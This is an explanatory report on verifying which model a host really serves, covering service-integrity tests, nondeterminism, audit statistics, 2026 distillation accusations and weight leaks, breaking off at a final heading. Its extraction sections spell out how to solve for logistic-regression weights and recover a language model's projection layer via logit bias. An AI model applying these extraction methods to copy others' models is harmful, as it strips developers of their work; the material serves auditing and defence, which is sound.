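# Verifying a Hosted Machine-Learning Model: Developer, Host and Independent Validator

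## The parties to a hosted model and what it means to serve the right one

In machine learning as a service, a company runs a trained model on its own machines and sells access to it, usually priced by use. A customer sends an input, such as a question, a photograph or a file of code, and receives the model's answer. Most people and firms that use large language models use them this way, because few have the hardware to run one.

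The company that runs a model is often not the company that trained it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock. For example, Anthropic delivers a Claude model, and AWS copies it into accounts that Anthropic cannot enter. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, model suppliers do not see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the models' responses. Anthropic makes human review of traffic a condition of access to its Claude Fable models, but AWS handles that review. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days, may read it, and sends none of it to Anthropic.

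Anthropic is the *developer* here, which trained the model and owns it. AWS is the *host*, and whoever pays for answers is the *customer*. Some developers host their own models, which merges two roles. An *intermediary* is a reseller or router that passes requests between customer and host. A *validator* is independent of developer and host, and checks which model is really answering. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) describes a market of this kind for image classifiers, in which a broker sells a licensed model that it cannot inspect. A separate verification server does the checking, because a host that profits from cheating should not check itself.

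The parties differ in their access to the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that, together with its architecture, determine what it computes. A party that can read the weights has *white-box* access, while one that can only send inputs and look at outputs has *black-box* access. The host has white-box access to the running copy and sees all the traffic. The customer has black-box access. The developer holds the original weights, so it knows exactly what should be running, but it can query the deployed copy only as a customer would.

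Some forms of black-box access reveal more than others. A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called *log-probabilities*, which give a validator much more information than the chosen token alone but also help anyone trying to steal the model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of security research on hosted models, recount how Carlini and colleagues used log-probabilities to recover one layer of OpenAI production models for under $20, after which developers restricted the feature.

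Zhou and colleagues distinguish four forms of deployment by who controls what. With a *public API*, the host controls everything behind the interface. In a *dedicated* deployment, common in finance, healthcare and government, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. In an *intermediated* deployment, the customer goes through a reseller, which merely claims that its answers come from a particular upstream model. A *decentralised* deployment splits the model across machines with different owners.

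The customer is probably worst off when buying through a reseller. According to Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, a reseller can replace the customer's settings, insert hidden instructions, rewrite the response, or send some requests to a cheaper model, all without the customer seeing it. Researchers buy from such services too. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed API responses, cites an audit that found 17 unofficial "shadow" services in use across 187 papers.

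### What a model's name leaves open

The version-control system Git identifies each saved state of a program by a hash, a short value computed from the contents, so different contents get a different identifier. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the public name of a hosted model is not tied to what it refers to in this way. In their account, a name $i$, used in a context $c$ (a time, a region, a customer's account), *resolves* to a configuration $r(i;c)$. The configuration includes the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the customer's text), the safety filters, the decoding settings that control how the model picks tokens, the serving software and the hardware. The name is stable over a set of contexts $C$ if $r(i;c)$ is the same for every $c$ in $C$.

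A model's name can fail this test even when nobody cheats. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. The name stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, so a researcher who had evaluated the model a week earlier could not tell whether the findings still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis also tested the most detailed identifier then available, a string called system_fingerprint that OpenAI attached to responses to indicate the configuration behind them. From March to May 2026 they sent the same prompt, with the same settings, 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. Four of the six were dated snapshots, which OpenAI documents as pinned versions. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different strings, and the most common string never appeared in more than 18.8% of responses. The string is therefore useless as an identifier. The results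 are weaker evidence that the models themselves kept changing, because OpenAI does not document what makes the string change, and a new value might mean new weights or just a different group of machines.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, tested behaviour more directly. The study put 96 questions calling for one-word answers, such as "Name a sound", to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to competing hosts, and compared the answers with profiles of 94 models. Ninety-two endpoints matched their advertised models. One advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4. It identified itself as Gemma 4, and the token counts on its bills matched Gemma 4's. Of the other three, one looked like the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remained unresolved.

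So outright swaps look rare on that marketplace. The count says less about milder alterations, since a degraded copy of a model would usually still resemble that model more than any other, and 18 of the 92 matching endpoints differed detectably from other hosts of the same model. There are several ordinary ways for that to happen:

- Hosts *quantise* models, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits where the original used 16, which saves memory and money and shifts the answers somewhat. OpenRouter's hosts declare anything from 16-bit to 4-bit precision, or nothing at all.
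- Reasoning settings vary. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had the model reason before practically every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time.
- Someone may add text ahead of the customer's message. A one-line question cost 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Parikh could not see the added text, or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had put it there.
- The software that executes the model matters more than one would guess. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a survey by Pape and colleagues in which five such programs ran the same weights with the same prompts, settings, precision and hardware, and scores on a school-mathematics test spread over 16.6 percentage points.

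A customer can get different results from the same model depending on the host. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for one open model, gpt-oss-120B, and found that their scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition differed by up to 9.5 points. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) observed that the length of text a model accepts can also depend on the host.

### Service integrity

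If a name promises so little, a contract has to say what would count as keeping the promise. Zhou and colleagues call the property *service integrity* and define it by two conditions, one on the answers and one on the bill:

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}:\quad D\big(S(x),\,M^*(x)\big) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad c(S,x) = \pi\big(\tau_S(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the workload, the set of inputs the contract covers, and $x$ is any one of them. $M^*$ is the model the customer contracted for, and $S$ is the system that actually answers. A language model usually samples its tokens according to their probabilities, so one prompt has many possible answers. $S(x)$ and $M^*(x)$ therefore denote probability distributions over outputs, under the published decoding settings. $D$ is the agreed measure of distance between two such distributions, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance the parties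 will tolerate.

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and the contracted model answers "yes" 70% of the time and the served model 64%. If $D$ is total variation, a common distance equal to half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, then it is $(0.06+0.06)/2 = 0.06$. The host passes if $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and fails if it is 0.05. Real answers run to thousands of tokens, so there are too many possible answers to list. In practice, a validator estimates the distance from samples on a small part of the workload.

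For billing, $\tau_S(x)$ is the number of tokens the service actually used on $x$, including reasoning tokens that the customer pays for but never sees. $\pi$ is the published price as a function of that number, and $c(S,x)$ is the amount charged. If the price is $10 per million tokens and a request uses 6,000 hidden tokens and 500 visible ones, the bill should be 6.5 cents. A host that reports 9,000 tokens and charges 9 cents breaks the billing condition. A host could instead make the model ramble until it really does use 9,000 tokens, which would make the 9-cent bill correct. Zhou and colleagues address this by defining the output as the complete sequence, including hidden tokens, so the padding counts as a shift in distribution and breaks the condition on distance.

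### Why the tolerance cannot be zero

An honest host running the right weights would still fail a test that required identical outputs. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$ returns 0, but if it calculates $10^{20}-10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

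Thinking Machines attribute the change in order from one request to the next to batching. A host processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch rises and falls with demand. The *kernels* (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the answer one customer gets depends, very slightly, on how busy the server was. Another common explanation is that some parallel processors happen to finish before others. Thinking Machines reject it because the operations a language model uses to produce text do not depend on which processor finishes first, and repeating the same calculation on the same data gives the same bits every time. *DiFR* (2025) adds another source of variation for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. In these models, the choice of sub-network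 can depend on the other requests in the batch.

*LLM-42* (2026) describes how these tiny differences grow as they carry over from layer to layer and token to token, until one of them changes a word. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model set to take the most likely token every time (*greedy decoding*, or temperature zero), which in theory removes chance. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers differed from that word on. Across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, and zero in 32-bit. Parikh cites a test in which a larger model, Qwen3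 235B, gave 80 distinct completions to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero.

Engineers can remove much of this variation by using kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A validator could then rerun a request and require an exact match, but *DiFR* notes that this works only while the model, software and device all stay fixed. Competing hosts use different software and chips, so validators still have to allow some tolerance.

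How much tolerance to allow is a harder question, because honest hosts can differ for reasons other than rounding. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) ran a coding agent on Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that a host might legitimately choose, and measured how far each moved the agent's behaviour from the default. Three of these configurations moved it by 4.6 to 13.5 standardised units, while three altered versions of the model, including a 4-bit copy and one with its refusals removed, moved it by only 1.7 to 3.1. A tolerance $\epsilon$ just wide enough to pass every permitted configuration also passed all three altered models, so no single $\epsilon$ can separate the two groups. *CertClaim* concludes that the contract should list the permitted configurations, and that a host should pass if any one of them accounts for all the evidence. This seems right, though hosts would have to disclose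 much more than a model name.

### Authenticity, ownership and theft

Service integrity concerns *authenticity*, or whether the model being served is the one the host promised. People easily confuse this with *ownership* (whose model it is) and *theft* (whether someone copied it without permission).

The difference matters because a test designed for one purpose works badly for another. A customer checking authenticity wants test inputs whose answers change as soon as anyone tampers with the model. A developer who suspects that a rival's product is a disguised copy wants a signal that survives the rival's efforts to alter the copy. Ristea and Mavroudis make this distinction for watermarks, which owners design to last through fine-tuning (further training), quantisation and similar changes. A secretly quantised copy of a model should therefore fail an authenticity check but pass an ownership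 check.

Proving theft takes more evidence than either. Parikh found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, answers most like Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and that Qwen3 235B's closest match is Palmyra X5. He claims only that they answer alike, not that one derives from the other. Even proof of derivation would not show whether the developer had permission, and companies commonly build on each other's models. Writer, for example, names GLM-5.2 as the base of Palmyra's successor. To show theft, an owner needs evidence about licences and about how the model was copied, whether someone leaked the weights or recovered the model's abilities by querying it.

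### False accusations and missed substitutes

A validator with black-box access has to use statistics to test whether the host is serving the promised model, and such a test can accuse an honest host or miss a substitute. Suppose the promised model, when asked to choose between A and B, picks A 60% of the time, and a cheap substitute picks it 40% of the time. The validator asks 50 times and accuses the host if A comes up 23 times or fewer. This test wrongly accuses an honest host in about 3% of audits, which is its *false positive rate*, and catches the substitute in about 84%, which is its *power*. Against a lightly quantised copy that picks A 55% of the time, the power drops to 13%. Asking 200 times with a cut-off of 108 raises the power to close to 100% against the 40% model and about 42% against the quantised copy, with a false positive rate of about 5%.

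Validators usually choose in advance the false positive rate they will accept, often 5%, and call it the *significance level*. Whether 5% is strict enough depends on how many hosts are honest. Suppose four of 100 hosts serve the wrong model, and the test has a power of 77.4%, the median that Zhou and colleagues quote for an established method called model equality testing. The test will catch about three of the four, but it will also flag about five of the 96 honest hosts, so most of the hosts it flags will be honest.

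That assumes an honest host behaves like the validator's reference copy, which it may not. These tests start from a *null hypothesis*, that the suspect endpoint and the reference have the same output distribution, and the validator accuses the host when the data would be too surprising if it were true. A different system prompt makes the null hypothesis false even when an honest host has swapped nothing. Lu and colleagues tested honest services running Qwen3.5-27B. Their own measurements led to an accusation in 68.6% of audits when they compared the services with the default configuration alone, and in 1.4% when they allowed all nine configurations. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because a larger sample detects a harmless difference more reliably. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that an injected system prompt raised the false positive rates of two text-based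 tests to 67% and 53%, against 7% for their own test, which examines the tools an agent chooses to call. Miao and colleagues present their audit as a check on how an endpoint behaves, and say that a rejection cannot by itself distinguish a substituted model from a hidden prompt.

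## Copying a model by querying it

An attacker can copy part of a model without access to its weights, because each answer carries some information about the model. In *exact recovery*, the attacker collects enough answers to treat them as equations and solve for the weights. In *imitation*, the attacker trains a second model to give similar answers, without learning the original's weights. Both count as *extraction* when the developer has not agreed to them. Exact recovery can recover all the weights of a small model, but researchers attacking commercial language models have recovered only one layer. Developers' complaints in 2026 have been about imitation, and it is still unclear how much of the original model's ability the imitator gains.

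### Solving for the weights

The exact method dates from a time when hosted models were small. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, examined services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others that let a business train a model on its own data and then query it over the internet. All of them supported *logistic regression*, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from $d$ numbers called features:

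$$f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+\beta),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $w$ holds one weight for each feature, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The owner's secret therefore consists of $d+1$ numbers. But anyone can undo $\sigma$. If the service returns a probability $p$, then

$$w\cdot x+\beta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

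The attacker chooses $x$ and receives $p$, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. With $d+1$ independent queries, there are as many equations as unknowns and only one solution.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on two features. The attacker needs three queries:

| Query $(x_1,x_2)$ | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $\beta=-0.5$ |
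| (1, 0) | 0.8176 | 1.5 | $w_1+\beta=1.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | $w_2+\beta=-1.5$ |

So $\beta=-0.5$, $w_1=2$ and $w_2=-1$. The attacker now has the whole model and can calculate, without another query, that an applicant at (1, 1) scores $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. The queries must be independent. For example, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on one line and would reveal nothing about $w_2$.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on models they had trained on public data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. At Google's prices, the attack would have cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on how much data the owner trained on, so spending more on training data does not make a model of this type more expensive to steal.

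A small neural network takes more work to copy because its equations are not linear. The attacker has to guess the parameters and adjust them until the copy's probabilities match those the service returned. This is close to imitation, since the attacker is fitting a model to another model's answers. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time.

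The obvious defence is to return less information. In the lender's case, rounding probabilities to two decimals does little, because the attacker still recovers weights of about 2.01 and −1.03, which give a usable copy. Returning only "yes" or "no" helps more. Tramèr and colleagues still copied several types of model to over 99% agreement from labels alone, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

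A copy can also expose the people in the training data. An earlier attack reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's outputs, but would have needed about 800,000 queries to do so for all 40 people the model was trained to recognise. Tramèr and colleagues did it with 41,216 queries by first copying the model and then attacking the copy locally.

### One layer of a language model

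A large language model has billions of weights, and they act on each other through many non-linear layers, so nobody can write down the equations and solve them as above. The last step is an exception. By that point the model has turned the text so far into a list of $H$ numbers, the *hidden state* $h$, and $H$ is the model's *hidden width*. It then multiplies $h$ by a *projection matrix* $W$, which has one row for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary:

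$$z=Wh$$

The result $z$ is a list of $V$ scores called *logits*, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The attack depends on the vocabulary being much larger than the hidden width. A vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens or more, while the hidden width is typically a few thousand.

In a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of one, $h$ is a single number and $W$ is a single column, say $(2,-1,3)$. A prompt that produces $h=2$ gives the logits $(4,-2,6)$, and one that produces $h=0.5$ gives $(1,-0.5,1.5)$. The logits for every prompt lie on one line through three-dimensional space. With a hidden width of two, they would lie on a plane. In general, $z$ is a linear combination of the $H$ columns of $W$, so every logit vector the model can produce lies in a space of at most $H$ dimensions, even though it has $V$ entries.

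An attacker can therefore collect logit vectors from many prompts and count how many are linearly independent. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches $H$, and then stops. The same vectors reveal $W$, apart from a choice of coordinates. In the toy model, the attacker cannot tell $W=(2,-1,3)$ from $W=(4,-2,6)$ with every hidden state halved, because both give the same logits.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method in the attack on OpenAI's models mentioned earlier, which cost under $20. They recovered the projection matrices of two models, ada and babbage, and found that the models' hidden widths, which OpenAI had not confirmed, were 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the width and estimated that recovering the full matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta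 (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same geometry to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but an attacker could recover the full logit vector by using *logit bias*, a setting that lets a customer raise or lower the score of a chosen token. A large bias brings any token into the returned list. The attacker then subtracts the bias and compares the token's log-probability with that of a fixed reference token, which gives the difference between their logits. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives the whole vector, up to an additive constant. OpenAI and Google later restricted how customers could combine the two features, which also reduced the information available to honest auditors.

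Neither team recovered the full weights. The projection matrix only turns a finished hidden state into token scores, and the layers that compute the hidden state stayed secret, so the matrix alone cannot answer questions. Finlayson and colleagues also found that the leak can be used to identify models, because each model's logits occupy a space of their own. One full logit vector is enough to identify which model produced it.

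### Training on the answers

An imitator leaves the weights alone and goes for the behaviour. *Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. The imitator sends the teacher prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, records the answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to make those answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

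If the teacher model outputs "yes" to a question 70% of the time, about 700 of 1,000 recorded answers will be "yes", and the student model that best fits those answers will also output "yes" about 70% of the time. Log-probabilities would reveal the 70% in one query, but the student can also learn it from many plain-text answers. The 2024 restrictions therefore did little to prevent imitation.

A student model can learn more from a teacher's written reasoning than from its final answers alone. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, but the reasoning shows every step. Developers have therefore started to hide the reasoning or show customers only a summary of it. A teacher can also write exercises for the student or grade its attempts, and the grades then guide the student's training (*reinforcement learning*).

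Much of this is ordinary practice. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and researchers distil models built by others. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that began with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated and processed them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar.

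The dispute is mainly about permission and concealment. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls distillation *adversarial* when it uses fraudulent accounts and deliberately circumvents defences. Trade-secret law may not prohibit even this kind of distillation. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. LawAI thinks the case would be different if distillers could obtain information that customers never see, such as full reasoning chains.

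### The accusations of 2026

In a letter dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. Google published a report the same day describing a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* covers both documents.

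Eleven days later, Anthropic reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The company said it had traced the traffic through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors. Most of the traffic concerned coding, multi-step reasoning and the use of software tools. The DeepSeek accounts also used Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme.

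In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI then issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and wrote that the six firms had extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also made the much stronger claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

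The advisory is weaker support for that claim than its authorship suggests. The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how hard the firms tried but not how much they gained. Some details also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. They also list GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, among Moonshot's sources. The advisory is not fully independent of the companies' own accusations either. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly backed the investigation.

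In its report of 30 September, OpenAI was more careful about attribution. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports that OpenAI found a campaign that began on 1 July, surged late that month, and aimed to reproduce its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group. If OpenAI is right about the campaign's aim, this is closer to the kind of case that LawAI thought trade-secret law might cover.

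Some support comes from outside the companies. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, "Stolen Thoughts", a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions, showed that outsiders could obtain hidden reasoning from proprietary models. It suggested that Moonshot may have done so, and also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In late October, The Information reported that new models from Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its sources were unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

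DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters about the October story, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a separate accusation from Anthropic that month. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese government publicly rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese developers.

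Chinese officials took a softer position in private. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where they defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Critics also point out that the accusers built their own models on other people's work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese firms' conduct differed from their own and got no reply. This criticism weakens the moral case against the campaigns but has no bearing on whether they happened.

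### How much a student learns

Even if the accusations are all true, the imitators may not have gained much. The best evidence in 2023 suggested that they would not. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but not its knowledge. People rated these models highly because their answers were fluent, confident and well organised, but the answers were often false. On a test of factual questions, models trained on a broad range of ChatGPT's output did no better than before, and some did worse.

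That finding is probably a poor guide to 2026. It concerned attempts to copy all of ChatGPT's abilities, and a student model will not learn a fact from a few thousand answers about other things. The campaigns that Anthropic describes used large numbers of queries to target narrow skills, and the companies behind them already had capable models to build on. Teaching a capable model how to work through a long programming task is different from teaching a weak model facts.

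More data from a better teacher doesn't always improve the student. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis from a newsletter on AI research, calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of impact and notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student unexpectedly worse. The number can also look misleadingly small. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of Anthropic's total, but 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai study.

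Anthropic claims that the accused firms' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Mediafax reports that sources in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and architectures. Both can be true, and the two sides haven't published enough to establish how much each contributed. Anthropic can tell from its logs that someone collected the answers, but not whether they were used in training or whether that training produced a better model. The MiniMax case comes closest to showing that they were useful. Anthropic says it caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that Claude model's release. MiniMax presumably found the data useful, but Anthropic is the only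 source for this account and did not measure the gain.

A proper test would train two models identically, except that only one would see the teacher's answers, and score both on tasks that neither had seen. The accused firms could run this test but have no obvious reason to publish the result. An outside laboratory could train an open model of similar strength on a known quantity of Claude's or GPT's answers and measure the improvement in each skill. This would show how much a rival could have gained, but showing that a particular rival did gain would also require its training records, from a court case or a named insider. A resemblance between the two models' answers is weaker evidence, partly because text written by popular models is all over the web and may be in anyone's training data.

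There is a similar disagreement about safety. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with, for example, biological weapons. But in the 2023 study, the models trained to imitate ChatGPT inherited its caution and became less toxic than the models they started from. This is probably because a student model learns whatever is in its training data. Broad conversations with ChatGPT include refusals, while millions of exchanges about coding contain few. Anthropic's worry therefore seems reasonable for the campaigns it describes, but it does not hold for distillation in general.

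### Defences and what they cost

Developers try to detect distillation from patterns across many requests, because any single request may look innocent. Anthropic's warning signs are large volumes of requests concentrated on a few skills, repetitive prompts, and coordination between accounts. One reseller network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. By February, Anthropic had built classifiers to detect such traffic, tightened its checks on new accounts, and begun sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers.

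On 12 October, Anthropic said distillers were now extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the company as saying that its safeguards wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of legitimate use and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists the measures as limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract that data, and bans, usage caps and charges for persistent abusers.

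The figure is narrower than the headlines suggest because it covers only Claude's reasoning, not the ordinary answers that every customer receives, which are also useful for training. Anthropic can only count extraction that it recognises, so the total excludes any campaign that goes unnoticed. As Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out, the results rest on the company's internal evaluations, and Anthropic says it does not know how long the defences will hold.

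The restrictions also burden legitimate customers. If the 0.1% error rate applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 in every million legitimate requests are wrongly blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude returns nothing. Some developers had to rewrite their software to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic says it has also given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

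Account checks can't stop a distiller who never opens an account. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs of legitimate users' conversations with American models. The model's developer sees only a real customer asking genuine questions, because the copying happens later and elsewhere.

Another approach is to make the model's answers less useful for training a copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) describes a way to alter the probabilities from which a model picks its next token, so that its reasoning is still useful to readers but a student model trained on it learns much less. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a blunter method, in which developers "subtly alter responses" to accounts they suspect.

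This second proposal conflicts with service integrity. If the developer wrongly suspects a customer, that customer pays for the promised model but receives a worse one without being told, which is what an authenticity check is meant to detect. A validator is especially likely to be suspected, because it too sends many similar prompts, perhaps from several accounts. It might then report that the model is degraded when most customers receive the promised one. A developer using this defence should at least disclose it in the contract and give the validator a way to identify itself that the host cannot exploit. Openly blocking a suspicious request is better, because everyone can see what happened.

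### What an authenticity check can do about copying

An honest host does not prevent any of this. Zhou and colleagues treat the customer who only sends queries and the provider who misreports what it serves as separate adversaries, and a defence against one does little against the other. If anything, honest service helps the imitator, because a host that delivers exactly the contracted model also delivers the answers a distiller wants to train on. Secretly substituting a cheaper model would spoil that data. The validator compares the served model with the promised one and reports a match, but it cannot see who else queries the model or what they do with the answers.

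Authenticity checks help when a copy, or the original, appears under the wrong name. For example, a host could distil an expensive model into a cheap one and keep selling it as the original. The 2023 results suggest that a validator trying to detect this should include hard factual questions rather than rely on tone and format, which imitators copy easily.

The reverse can also happen. According to The Tribune, Anthropic found that Claude was answering queries customers had sent to Moonshot's Kimi models, including a query linked to the Chinese military that sought analysis of closed-circuit television footage. A validator with a trusted copy of Kimi could have detected the substitution from the answers alone, but it would have needed Anthropic's records to learn whether anyone was also keeping those answers to train on.

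## Leaked or resold weights and how a copy is traced

Someone who gets hold of a model's weights has the model itself and never needs to query the original again, whereas a distiller has to collect many answers and ends up with an imitation. The weights are stored in one or more files. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone who can read the files can copy them, which could include an employee of the host, a company licensed to run the model on its own machines, a customer trying out an early version, or an intruder on a server.

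The best-known leak is that of Miqu-1-70B, a model that appeared on the forum 4chan in January 2024. The Decoder reports that in most of the first tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French developer Mistral. According to VentureBeat, some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model (post reproduced in Dataconomy, 2024). Mistral had made that model by retraining Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to start work quickly with a few selected customers.

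That customer was entitled to its copy, so better security on Mistral's own servers would not have prevented the leak. A watermark can show which recipient's copy leaked if each copy carries a different mark, but a mark shared by all copies shows only whose model it is.

The clearest case of 2026 came from a break-in at Fireworks AI, a host that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October it found that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Its first statement reported no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026). On 9 November Fireworks revised this, saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 takes "incomplete models"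 to mean incomplete model weights.

Intruders got in again on 24 October, this time through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A developer who gives weights to a host is therefore also trusting the host's suppliers, and may wait weeks to learn what the intruders took. None of these reports mentions anyone running or selling the stolen models, and an incomplete model may not be worth much.

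Criminals can also sell access to a model without having its weights. Greig describes what Google's security researchers call LLMjacking, in which thieves take over an organisation's paid access to a language model and sell it on. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day. Fireworks said its own breaches were part of this wider string of attacks. The legitimate host is still running the model, so there is no stolen copy to trace, and the evidence is in account and billing records.

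### Two ways to mislabel a model

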